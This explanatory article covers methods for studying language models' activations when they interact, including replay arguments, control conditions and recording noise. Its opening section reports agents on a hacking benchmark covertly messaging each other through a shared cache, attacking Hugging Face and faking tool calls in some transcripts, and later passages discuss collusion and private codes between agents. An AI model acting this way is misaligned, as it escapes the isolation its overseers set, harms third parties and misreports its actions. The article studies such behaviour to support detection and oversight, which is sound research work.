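# Detecting emergent activation patterns when AI models interact

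## How a second model can change a first model's activations

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, and interpretability researchers record them to learn how a model arrives at its output. They usually study one model at a time. But models now often work in groups, reading and answering what the others write, which raises the question of whether anything happens inside a model during these exchanges that doesn't happen when it works alone. Researchers tend to call whatever they find "emergent", but the word covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one can fail to support another.

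### Two cases that prompt the question

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was one running instance of a model with its own instructions and text to read, and OpenAI intended each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in the cache of a shared software repository, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents together reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

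METR worked from text: more than 70,000 messages and files from the improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that include the reasoning the models wrote before acting. Its list of main data sources includes no activation recordings. METR also could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, an internal research prototype according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI told METR it had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to researchers.

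The other case comes from the system card (a safety report on a new model) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic connected two instances of the model, gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and let them talk. In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages made of empty space. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 such transcripts, about 96 times on average. Anthropic called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process drifts toward from many different starting points. The evidence was again what the model wrote and did. Anthropic left the analysis of model internals to future evaluations, and a brief search found no activation-level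 study of these conversations.

### What happens inside a model that reads a message

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) uses a simple game. Model A receives the sentence "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens." Model B receives only the question "Which country is Alice in?" In the ordinary version, A writes B a message, the software places it in B's input along with the question, and B should answer "Greece".

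B's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. B's context consists of all the tokens in its instructions, the messages it has received and the text it has written so far. Each token gets a vector, which is a list of numbers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the models in the study, the list has 4,096 entries.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of this size. At each position, a layer uses the current vector and those at earlier positions to compute an update, which it adds to the current vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream because every layer adds to it. At the bottom of the stack, the vector for the last token of the question carries little beyond that token's identity. Higher up, it can also carry information from "Acropolis", many positions earlier. Ramesh and Li cite earlier work which found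 that, by about halfway up, a model has added facts from its weights to its representation of a named thing. That work also found that the last layers turn this representation into a prediction of the next word and lose some of the detail.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether B's activations carry the information that Alice is in Greece. One tool is a probe. The researcher runs B on many messages, half of them placing someone in Greece, saves the vector h at the last token of each run, and fits a small classifier of the form

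score = w · h + b

so that the score comes out high for the Greek cases and low for the others. The fitted vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to pick a property beforehand. It is a second, smaller network that learns thousands of directions, called features, from a large sample of activations. It rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few features, each with its own strength. One feature might be active on text about Greece and another on greetings. People label the features by looking at the texts on which they are active, and these labels can be wrong.

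### Why a replay gives the same activations

A model is frozen when nobody changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, while it runs. For a frozen model a simple argument settles what a partner can and cannot do. Write h(ℓ, t) for the vector at layer ℓ and token position t. At the bottom, h(0, t) depends on the token at position t and on the weights. Every layer then computes

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + Uℓ( h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t) )

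where Uℓ, the update at that layer, is a fixed function of its inputs and the weights. If the vectors entering a layer depend only on the weights and the tokens so far, the vectors leaving it do too. This holds at the bottom, so it holds all the way up. With W for the weights:

h = f(W, context)

No term in f represents the partner. Whether A wrote the sentence about the Acropolis a second ago or a researcher pasted it in from a log a year later, B receives the same tokens and computes the same numbers, apart from small numerical noise from the hardware. Feeding a model a recorded transcript with no partner running is called a replay.

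Random sampling does not undermine this argument. A model usually picks its next token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so two live conversations with the same opening soon diverge. But sampling only determines which token is added to the context, and the log records that token. During a replay, the software reads each token from the log instead of sampling again. Ramesh and Li also rely on the fact that a model and its copy have identical activations when they read the same text. For benchmarks in which both models read the same question, Ramesh and Li never pair a model with a copy of itself, because the copy could pass on nothing new.

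What follows for an experiment is easiest to see with averages. Let g be any measurement on activations, such as a probe score, and let c run over all possible contexts. Then

average of g live − average of g solo = Σ [ P(c | live) − P(c | solo) ] × g( f(W, c) )

where "live" means runs with a partner that answers and "solo" means runs without one. The last factor is the same in both conditions. The whole difference comes from the bracket, that is, from how often each context arises. So a researcher who finds a higher score in live runs has learned something about contexts, and still has to say which property of them raised the score. Live contexts may be longer, or contain more praise, or mention AI more often. Any of these could move a probe.

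Each model's replies enter the other's context, so a slight tendency in either model can grow over thirty turns until the models write text that neither would have been likely to write at the start.

The identity depends on knowing the full context, which can differ from the conversation a reader sees. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls its tools and manages its state. The harness can add hidden text to the prompt or drop earlier parts of the conversation, so a replay needs the exact sequence of tokens that went into the model at each step.

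METR found that in roughly 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts, agents had faked tool calls by running a different command from the one on record. This is a serious problem for reconstructing the attack, but it matters much less for a replay, because the technique did not let an agent see output that was missing from its transcript. Gaps in the transcripts are a bigger problem for a replay. Many transcripts lack small stretches of activity, often because the agent's container had reset, and a replay that skips a stretch the model read computes the activations for a different context.

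### Contexts a model would not reach alone

Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, define emergent behaviours as patterns that arise from interaction and that nobody explicitly programmed into the individual agents. They criticise existing work, with some justification, for recording such behaviours without explaining them. Their definition is too loose for activations, though, because very different findings would satisfy it.

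The most modest finding is that a partner leads a model into contexts it would rarely or never reach by itself. Transcripts alone can establish this if the solo runs have as many tokens, an equally open prompt, and the same freedom to stop. Activations can then show what the model computes in those contexts.

The Claude conversations are a less clear example than they seem, because it is hard to say what the partner contributed. When Anthropic let the two instances end the conversation whenever they chose, the instances stopped after about seven turns, typically with thanks and before any of the spiritual material appeared. The presence of a second Claude was therefore not enough to produce that material, and having to keep going may matter as much.

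A second Claude doesn't seem to be necessary either. In automated tests where an auditor gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, the model still drifted into the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that single instances of GPT, Claude and Gemini models reliably produced first-person reports of experience when prompted to keep attending to their own processing. The paper compares this result with Anthropic's finding. The two match only partly, because the 2025 study prompted for self-reference directly while Anthropic's prompts were open-ended, but the result weakens the idea that models need a conversation partner to talk about consciousness.

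Later studies suggest that where a dialogue between models ends up depends heavily on the model. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used a judge model to sort dialogues into six phases and counted the last two as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. The researchers also traced each dialogue as a path through a space of sentence vectors. A separate text encoder produced these vectors, so they represent the messages, not the activations of the models that were talking.

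The emotion scores in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also suggest that researchers probably won't find one signature of interaction common to all models. Between the early and late parts of a conversation, the score for "neutral" fell from 0.570 to 0.457 for Claude Haiku and rose from 0.657 to 0.788 for Grok 4.1.

### A representation of the partner

A stronger claim is that B's activations contain information about A, such as that A is a model rather than a person, that A is another copy of B, or that an exchange is under way. Text alone cannot show whether this is true, because the claim is about what B computes.

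The replay identity limits what such a representation could be. Contexts with identical tokens give the same activations, so a probe on B can detect only what the text states or implies about a partner, not whether one is really running. A convincing experiment would therefore keep the messages fixed, vary the evidence about who wrote them, and check that the probe still works on kinds of evidence absent from its training data. Otherwise, the probe may be detecting only the phrase "another AI". To show that B uses the representation, the researcher would also have to alter it and observe a change in how B treats its partner.

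The nearest existing measurement, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), concerns a model's own role. Researchers instructed three openly available models to play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, according to Anthropic, and computed an average activation vector for each character. The axis is the difference between the default assistant's vector and the average of the character vectors. As Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user, it drifted along this axis, away from the assistant end. Limiting how far activations could move stabilised the model in situations that would otherwise have led to harmful output.

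The drift is a real change inside the model over the course of a conversation, and an intervention showed that it matters. It is not evidence that the model represents its partner. Replaying the user's messages and the model's replies would produce the same drift, and it is still unclear what in the text caused it.

### A pattern spread over several models

Some patterns may not be visible in any one model. For example, two agents could split a secret bit into two shares that each look random alone and reveal the bit only when combined. A probe that reads one agent's share would do no better than guessing, but a probe that reads both could recover the bit.

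The message board offers a looser example in text. METR randomly sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had at some point received an assignment that came, directly or through intermediaries, from a single coordinating agent called PHASEONE[big]. To reconstruct such chains, METR had to trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them, which it could not have done from one transcript.

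To make the same claim about activations, a researcher needs time-aligned recordings from all the models involved and evidence of a link beyond what shared text produces. After a few turns, A and B have largely the same conversation in their contexts, and hundreds of agents that read one board also share a great deal of text. This shared text will make their activations similar even without coordination. The problem is most serious when researchers are trying to detect collusion.

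### A channel other than text

Everything so far assumes that models affect each other by writing. Ramesh and Li built a system in which they do not. They run model A on its own prompt up to layer k and take the vector at the last token; call it a. They run B on its prompt up to layer j, where its last token has the vector b. Then they overwrite b with a combination of the two and let B carry on to its answer. They tried three combinations:

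- the sum, a + b
- the mean, (a + b)/2
- plain replacement, in which a takes the place of b

In the game about Alice, with two instances of LLaMA-3.1-8B and both layers set to 26, B answered 2% of the 100 questions correctly when the models could not communicate and 77% when A sent a written message. B reached 83% with replacement, close to the 86% scored by a single model that saw both prompts. Sum and mean did worse, at 71% and 70%, and much worse in the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B, at 34% and 36%. Ramesh and Li suspect that replacement works better because B always receives a vector of a kind it could have produced itself, whereas a sum is about twice the usual length.

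The activation spaces of two different models may not line up, so Ramesh and Li also used ordinary sentences to train a linear map from one space to the other. Passing activations does not always work better than debating in text. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the 3B and 8B models together scored 64% with activations and 75% with debate.

For the replay identity the consequence is plain. B's text contains only the question about Alice. Give A a sentence about the Acropolis in one run and a sentence about a landmark in another country in the next, and B's prompt stays the same, token for token, while its activations and its answer change. The formula holds again once the inserted vector counts as input:

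h = f(W, context, v)

Here v is the vector from A, together with the layer and position where it enters B. A complete record of B's run must include v.

If developers train B on its past conversations, its weights also change, from W to W′, and the same transcript then produces f(W′, context) instead of f(W, context). A researcher could measure this effect by running one fixed transcript through B before and after training. A comparison model, trained for equally long on text that didn't come from interactions, would show how much of the change any training would have caused.

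Replaying B's complete text through the weights supposedly in use can detect either channel. If the replayed activations differ from the recorded ones by more than numerical noise, something other than that text and those weights affected the recorded activations. The point where the mismatch begins helps show which channel was used. After a single insertion at the output of layer 26, the replay would still match at every layer for earlier tokens, and at every layer below the 26th from the insertion point on. Changed weights would usually cause a mismatch from the first token.

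## Choosing the conditions to compare

To find out which property of the context makes live runs differ from solo runs, a researcher needs several intermediate conditions, each changing as little of the text as possible.

### What changes when a partner joins

Suppose model B has to recommend a conference venue. In the solo condition, it reads a list of venues and writes a recommendation. In the live condition, it first discusses the list with model A for ten turns. The researcher applies a probe to B's activations just before the recommendation, and the live runs score higher.

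This is hard to interpret because so much has changed at once. The live context is several times as long, and markers divide it into turns. The conversation may have moved from venues to catering. Half of the text is in A's style. B's system prompt may now contain private instructions, such as a budget it must not reveal, and probably a line identifying the partner as another AI agent. Any of these could raise the score, and most of them don't require interaction, so a long, chatty document about catering might raise it too.

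Topic may be an especially important confound. *When Harry Meets Superman* (2025) tested how language models write a character's dialogue when researchers mask or reveal information about the other speaker. The models adapted easily to any topic but less easily to an unfamiliar conversation partner. The study measured text, not activations, but a probe may well also detect the topic more readily than the partner.

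Private instructions are easier to control for, because B can have the same ones in every condition, including the solo condition, where it has no one to hide the budget from. If only the live agents are told to collude, the contrast may detect nothing but the instruction. Agents who are told to collude and refuse are therefore a useful comparison.

### The conditions in order

The plain solo condition uses the same model, task and instructions for B as the live runs. Everything else can differ, so a difference between solo and live runs shows only that some property of the live text matters.

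In the length-matched condition, B still works alone, but the researcher pads its context with neutral text until it is as long as a live transcript. Either the added length or the content of the padding can cause a difference between this condition and the plain solo one. A difference from the live condition can come from anything about a conversation except its length.

B can also write both sides of the conversation. The software prompts B to write A's next message, puts it where A's message normally goes, and then prompts B to reply. This preserves the turns, the label and roughly the topic. It leaves out any information that only A has, and A's style if A is a different model. If live runs score no higher than these self-written runs, a second model wasn't necessary for the effect. Even when A is a copy of B, the two conditions differ slightly, because B writes A's messages with its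 own private instructions in view.

With a substitute partner, B receives messages that A wrote in a different conversation about the same venues. This condition adds A's style and knowledge, but A's messages don't depend on what B wrote. Any remaining gap between this condition and the live condition can reflect A's responsiveness to B and the history that builds up from it. The gap can also arise for a less interesting reason: a substitute may ignore B's questions or answer questions B never asked, and B may process an incoherent conversation differently. The researcher can reduce this problem by choosing substitute messages from the same stage of a similar conversation, but probably can't eliminate it.

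The live condition comes next, followed by an exact replay of each live transcript. In two further conditions, the researcher edits the transcript before replaying it.

One edit changes only the line that identifies A as another AI model, so that it identifies A as a person or as a copy of B. Any difference in B's activations then comes from the label. But B's replies stay fixed, and B wrote them under the original label, so the comparison leaves out how B would have behaved if it had been given the new label from the start. Including that requires new live conversations under each label, which will differ in much more than one line.

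The other edit paraphrases A's messages. If the effect remains, A's exact wording was not essential. If it disappears, the effect may depend on A's style, or on something else the paraphrase accidentally removed. Using more than one paraphrasing model helps, since each adds its own style.

The researcher should measure activations at the same turn and the same kind of token in all of these conditions, because activations drift over a long conversation even when nothing else of interest happens.

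### A worked example

This example uses invented average scores along one direction in B's activation space. Zero is the average of the solo runs, and one unit is their standard deviation. A's label is "another AI model" in every row except the last.

| Condition | Score | Change from the row above | What can explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0.0 | | |
| Solo, length-matched | 0.5 | +0.5 | Length, or the content of the padding |
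| Substitute partner | 1.1 | +0.6 | Turns, topic, A's style, A's label |
| Live | 1.4 | +0.3 | A's messages respond to B's |
| Replay of the live transcripts | 1.4 | 0.0 | Nothing should differ |
| Live transcripts relabelled "human" | 1.0 | −0.4 | The label |

Only 0.3 of the 1.4-standard-deviation difference between the solo and live conditions, about a fifth, depends on A's messages having been written in response to B's. The intermediate conditions account for the rest: padding B's context is enough to produce 0.5, and having B read messages from a partner that isn't answering it adds another 0.6. A researcher who ran only the solo and live conditions couldn't separate these effects and might well attribute the full 1.4 to interaction.

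The replay score must equal the live score for each transcript because B reads the same tokens with the same weights. A replay score of 1.2 would indicate a mistake in the experiment, such as software formatting the turns differently. The replay condition therefore provides no evidence about interaction, but it tests whether the logs are good enough for the edits that follow.

Relabelling the live transcripts lowers the score by 0.4. This is not a fourth part of the total, because the other three steps already add up to 1.4. The substitute condition also used the label "another AI model", so the 0.6 presumably includes part of the label's effect.

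The comparison is more complicated if the label and the partner's responsiveness interact. Suppose the researcher also relabels the substitute-partner transcripts as "human", and they score 1.0 (also an invented number).

| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "another AI model" |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute partner | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Live partner | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Under the "human" label it makes no difference whether the partner responds to B. Under the AI label it adds 0.3. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two label effects:

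(1.4 − 1.0) − (1.1 − 1.0) = 0.3

How much of the rise from 1.0 to 1.4 is attributed to the label depends on which condition the researcher changes first. If the researcher changes the label first, the label accounts for 0.1 and responsiveness for 0.3. If the researcher makes the partner responsive first, responsiveness accounts for nothing and the label for 0.4. Since neither order is more correct, it is sensible to report all four cells and to say that the extra 0.3 appears only when the partner is both responsive and labelled as an AI.

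This is also a reason not to read too much into the single column of steps in the first table. Each step shows the effect of a change given what was already in place, so a different order of conditions could give different steps.

### What a substitute partner can reveal

The clearest demonstration of the substitute-partner control comes from a study of text. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game with tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names. Both agents see a board of 20 pieces, but only one sees which piece is the target. That agent describes the target, and the other has to pick it. People who play this game repeatedly settle on short private names. A first description such as "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur".

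The GPT-5 agents also used the same words as each other, which could suggest that they were developing a shared vocabulary. To check this, the researchers built pseudo-pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from another pair that described the same target at about the same point in the game. Where possible, they also matched the number of turns and the outcome. Both speakers in a pseudo-pair had experience with the target, but not with each other. The full dataset of 45 agent pairs and 42 human pairs yielded 20 agent pseudo-pairs and 21 human ones.

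The substitution made almost no difference for the agents. On average, 97.9% of turns in real pairs contained at least one expression that both speakers used, compared with 98.2% in pseudo-pairs. For people, the odds of such a turn were 6.85 times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the agents' overlap to vocabulary from their shared training and to verbosity. The agents used about 59 tokens per turn, compared with about 7 for people, and a longer description of a tangram is more likely to share a word with someone else's by chance.

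The control works as intended here. The real agent pairs showed near-perfect alignment, and without the control, someone could easily have attributed it to the interaction. However, I would be cautious about the stronger conclusion that interaction contributes nothing.

When almost every turn contains a shared expression, real pairs have no room to score higher than pseudo-pairs. Real agent pairs did score modestly higher in the middle rounds on a finer measure, the amount of shared material in each round. The agents also had less opportunity than people to develop names for the tangrams. Their sessions ended as soon as one of them leaked the target's tag, so they mentioned each tangram only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people.

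Wang and colleagues rearranged finished conversations. That isn't enough for activations, which a researcher can record only by feeding B the substitute messages.

### Changing a single message

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, measured internal states in agents far simpler than language models. Each agent was a small recurrent network with a hidden state, a list of 128 numbers carried from one step to the next. Two agents played ten-step episodes. Each had a private state with three possible values, and to earn the full reward each had to act correctly on both its own private state and its partner's. At every step an agent could stay silent or send one of six tokens, which had no preset meaning. The agents learned from scratch what to use them for.

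To measure the effect of one message, the researchers ran each episode twice, with the same states and the same random numbers. In the second run, they changed only the token the agent received from its partner. They measured the distance between the agent's hidden states in the two runs. Because everything else was identical, only the changed token could have caused any difference.

Some agents also received an echo of their own previous message, which was sometimes corrupted. Wu and Xiao changed the echoed token in the same way. They compared these agents with a yoked group, which trained with a feedback line in the same format. That line carried the agent's own token from the same step of a different episode, so it had the same mix of tokens and silences as a real echo but no connection to the current episode.

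| Training condition | Hidden-state change, partner's token | Hidden-state change, own token in feedback | Change in probability of speaking next, own token in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real echo | 2.89 | 1.77 | +0.23 |
| Yoked feedback | 3.19 | 0.09 | about 0 |

The yoked agents had learned to ignore a line that was of no use to them, so an extra stream of tokens isn't enough by itself to produce the response. But this result doesn't carry over directly to a language model with a substitute partner. The yoked agents had a whole training run to learn that their feedback was irrelevant, whereas a frozen language model has only the current conversation and may keep treating unrelated messages as replies.

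A large change in activations need not affect the behaviour that a researcher is measuring. In agents with a real echo, changing the partner's token moved the hidden state more than changing the echo did, but it barely changed the probability of speaking next (−0.0006).

Substituting a partner had a large effect on these agents, unlike on GPT-5. A token from the partner an agent had trained with raised its probability of identifying the partner's state from 0.33 (chance) to 0.80. Across 90 combinations of agents from different training runs, the average gain was 0.001. Each pair had developed its own code, so tokens from an agent in another run were uninformative or misleading. However, these agents had learned the code in their weights. Two frozen language models can develop a private code during a conversation only through the text in their contexts.

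The same method is easy to apply to a language model in replay. The researcher edits one of A's messages, leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged, and compares B's activations at a later token. If B writes new replies after the edit, sampling with the same random numbers helps keep the two conversations similar at first, but a single different token can make them diverge.

### Layout as a hidden difference

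Software often presents the same information differently in solo and live runs. B might read the venues as a table when it works alone and as a paragraph from A when it has a partner. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides good evidence that such differences in presentation can matter.

In one experiment, 17 agents occupied positions on a circle. At each of 100 steps, every agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. Nobody told the agents to gather. The description came in three forms. One consisted of six summary numbers. The other two were histograms with the same 24 values, one labelling each bin by its centre and the other by its limits.

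GPT-5.4 mini agents that read the summary numbers synchronised in all six runs at both positive settings for how far an action moved an agent. They never synchronised when they read either histogram. At the larger setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents synchronised in all six runs with each histogram, but in none with the summary. As a check, the researchers also ran a version in which actions had no effect on movement. The paths were then identical under all three descriptions, as expected.

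The summary numbers leave out detail that the histograms contain, so the information changed along with the layout. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that layout alone decided whether the agents synchronised. The two histograms do contain the same values, and neither synchronised the GPT agents.

To test the effect of layout alone, Ezaki and colleagues replayed 48 fixed states to the model in different forms and compared how often it chose each action. Their measure runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the action probabilities differed by 0.290 between the two histograms, but by only 0.092 between repeated measurements with the same histogram. In another test, putting the same six summary numbers into a table shifted the probabilities by 0.145 on average, although the estimated shift was zero for 27 of the 48 states. Adding irrelevant text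 shifted them by 0.414.

That last figure is a problem for the length-matched condition, which adds irrelevant text. The added text in this study changed the length, the surrounding content and the position of the numbers together, so we can't tell which was responsible. Other tests in the study gave little evidence that length alone was responsible. A researcher who pads B's context should therefore try several kinds of padding. If the score is 0.5 with an encyclopedia article and 0.1 with a weather report of the same length, something other than length is affecting it.

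The study recorded the agents' choices but not their activations. A frozen model computes its choice probabilities from its activations, so the activations must have differed too, but the study can't show where or along which direction.

### The partner's label and the model's own style

There is reasonable evidence that telling a model who its partner is changes what it writes. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) asked one model to explain mathematics problems to another. They told the explaining model either the other model's name or only that it was helping "another agent". Naming the partner generally improved the partner's accuracy, by up to 10% for weaker models such as Mistral-7B. Explanations for weaker partners also became more structured, for example with more bullet points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations, however, worked about equally well either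 way.

The model wrote new explanations under each label, so the comparison includes everything it did differently because of the label. This is closer to running new live conversations than to relabelling a transcript. The comparison is also between a named model and an unnamed agent, so it does not show what would happen if the label changed from a model to a person.

A partner's writing style can also reveal its identity. Choi and colleagues also showed models a single response and asked which family of models had written it. Models were best at recognising their own family, though often far from reliable. On mathematics problems, the GPT models scored 0.37 for recognising GPT, where 1 would be perfect. Even this limited ability is a problem for relabelling. If B reads Claude-like text labelled "human", the label and the style conflict, and a change in activations could come from that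 conflict.

One way around this is to keep the label fixed and change the model behind it. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), a model questions a partner that is either another instance of the same model or a different model instructed to imitate it, and then has to decide which it is. Replaying such conversations would show whether activations differ between a real copy and a good imitation. But the instructions raise the subject of identity from the beginning, so a probe might find representations that would not arise in an ordinary conversation.

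The most relevant work on activations concerns a model's ability to recognize its own writing. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) gave that model pairs of texts and asked which one it had written. At first it did surprisingly well, even when the other text came from another AI model. They then noticed that its own texts tended to be longer and that it was using length as a clue. When they trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still distinguish its writing from human writing, but mostly not from that of other chat models.

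To find a direction associated with these judgements, they took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, where the model had judged both correctly, and averaged the difference in activations between the two. They also removed components related to answering "yes" or "I". Adding the resulting vector in layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim authorship of every text in a test set, whoever had written it, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them. Adding the vector only while the model read a text, and not while it answered, also strongly affected its judgement.

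This direction affected whether the model treated a text as its own, but the experiments don't show whether it responds to a conversation partner. The researchers asked about authorship explicitly and used summaries, continuations and answers to questions, not messages from a partner. The results after trimming also raise the possibility that the direction mainly separates text by chat models from text by people. If so, it would be active in a conversation with almost any AI partner, and a researcher who compared a copy of B with a human could mistake that activity for recognition of a copy. A better test would compare the copy with a different chat model, using messages of equal length. Paraphrasing the copy's messages would then show how much of any remaining difference depends on their style.

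## Recording activations so that runs can be compared

Comparisons like these depend on small differences between vectors, and careless recording can produce differences just as large. The safest approach is to record activations after the conversation ends. While the models talk, the software saves everything they read and write. The researcher then feeds the saved text from every condition through one fixed set-up and records all the activations from it.

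### From saved text to comparable scores

In the conference venue example, B's log has to include tokens as well as readable text, because B may have written a word as two tokens that the software would turn into one when it splits the text again. The log also needs the chat template, the markers and line breaks that software adds around each message to show who is speaking. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open models have performed differently at different hosting providers. This could be due to differences in templates or to quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory), neither of which would show up in a readable transcript.

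The researcher then chooses layers. Early layers mostly reflect whichever token B is reading. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, could tell from activations after the third layer alone whether two runs were processing the same token. The last layers lose some of the detail, so middle layers are a sensible default, and *The Assistant Axis* mostly used the middle one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They could reliably read whether an answer was factual only in layers at least about a third of the way up, and their results varied little across those layers. It is best to choose a layer using solo data, because searching dozens of layers for the largest gap between live and solo runs will turn up a gap by chance.

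B's activations can be recorded at the last token of A's message or averaged over the message. By the last token, B has read the whole message, so a single vector can reflect all of it. But if one message ends in a question mark and another in a full stop, the comparison also picks up the difference in punctuation. An average depends less on any one token, and *The Assistant Axis* averaged over every token of a response. However, an average also reflects vocabulary, so a message about catering will differ from one about venues even if the same model wrote both.

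The most controlled option is to record activations at the same words in every run. Lampinen and colleagues added a fixed yes/no question to the end of a conversation, supplied the answer "Yes" or "No" themselves, and recorded the activation vector at that answer. Any difference between two points in the conversation must then come from the earlier context. However, the added question may itself shift the representation, and they could not rule this out. For B, the researcher could end every transcript with the same unfinished sentence, such as "The venue I recommend is", and check the result against the average activation over the preceding message.

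All of the text then goes through the model with the same weights, number format, GPU and batch size. This includes text from the live runs, even if the software saved their activations during the conversation, because B processes its own live reply one token at a time, while a replay can process the whole text at once, and the two can round differently. The original activations are still worth keeping for a sample of runs, because a replay omits anything that reached B by a route other than text.

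Finally, the researcher standardises each dimension with numbers taken only from solo runs:

z = (h − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension in the solo condition. Suppose raw scores average 2.0 in solo runs and 3.0 in live runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in each. The formula gives 0 and 1. If the researcher standardised each condition by its own mean, both would average 0 and the effect would vanish. Pooling equal numbers of solo and live runs would shrink the gap to 0.89, and adding more live runs would change it again. Khatri followed the same principle, and each probe kept the means and standard deviations of its training data when he applied it to other recordings.

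### How much two recordings of the same text differ

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation in results from identical requests to batch size, the number of texts a GPU processes together. Standard GPU software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

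If the agents in a many-agent experiment share a server, their traffic changes the batch size, so B's activations can change slightly while its partners are active, even if B reads none of their messages. The change carries no information about what the partners wrote, but it still makes the live and solo conditions differ.

To measure the noise floor, the researcher records activations on a few hundred saved transcripts twice, changing only the batch size, the GPU or the number format between recordings. A simple measure of the noise is the length of the difference between the two activation vectors, divided by the length of one of them. The researcher should also compute the change in whatever score the study reports, because a probe responds to only one direction and its score may not change in proportion to the whole vector.

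Khatri made such recordings for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts. He compared three number formats. Float32 uses 32 bits per number, while bfloat16 and float16 use 16. Float16 keeps more digits than bfloat16 but covers a smaller range.

| Format | Typical change in the vector at the end of the prompt | Runs with a different first generated token | Runs on different tokens by token 20 |
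|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | none for Llama and Qwen, about 0.00005% for Gemma | 0% | 0% |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 to 1.3% | 2.1% | 25% |
| float16 (Llama and Qwen only) | 0.13 to 0.17% | 0.4% | 3.6% |

The noise had no common direction. Going from a batch of 4 to a batch of 16 moved the vectors about as far as going from 4 to 8, as expected if each batch size gave an independent draw of rounding errors. The noise also grew little with depth. When the text was the same, the noise almost never changed a probe's verdict. At the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts differed between two recordings.

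This kind of noise is therefore unlikely to explain a difference between averages over many live and solo runs. But Khatri's probes had fairly easy tasks, such as recognising spam. A monitor that has to catch rare cases with few false alarms may be more sensitive to noise. Khatri also did not test larger batches or models.

Quantising the weights W changes them slightly, so the resulting error can have a consistent direction and may not average out over runs. The researcher can measure this effect by recording activations on the same tokens with the original and the quantised weights, but should then use only one set for the experiment.

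Rounding matters much more once a model generates text, because a tiny change can affect which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always picking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the software added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on Qwen3-8B, the fixed order raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, which seems acceptable for an experiment.

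*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also found bfloat16 much less stable than float16. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was run on competition mathematics with two GPUs, the standard deviation of the top token's probability averaged about 0.0054 in bfloat16 and 0.0006 in float16.

The noise floor should exclude differences that arise because two runs produced different text. By the twentieth generated token, 2.76% of Khatri's probe verdicts differed between two runs. The rate was 0.15% where the runs had produced the same tokens and 12.9% where they had not. Runs with different tokens made up about a fifth of the comparisons but roughly 96% of the changed verdicts. A researcher who generated every conversation twice and treated the whole difference as numerical noise would overestimate that noise about eighteenfold, and might dismiss a real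 effect. Variation between sampled conversations also matters, but it should be measured separately, by running several live conversations from the same starting prompt and recording each once.

### A few very large activations

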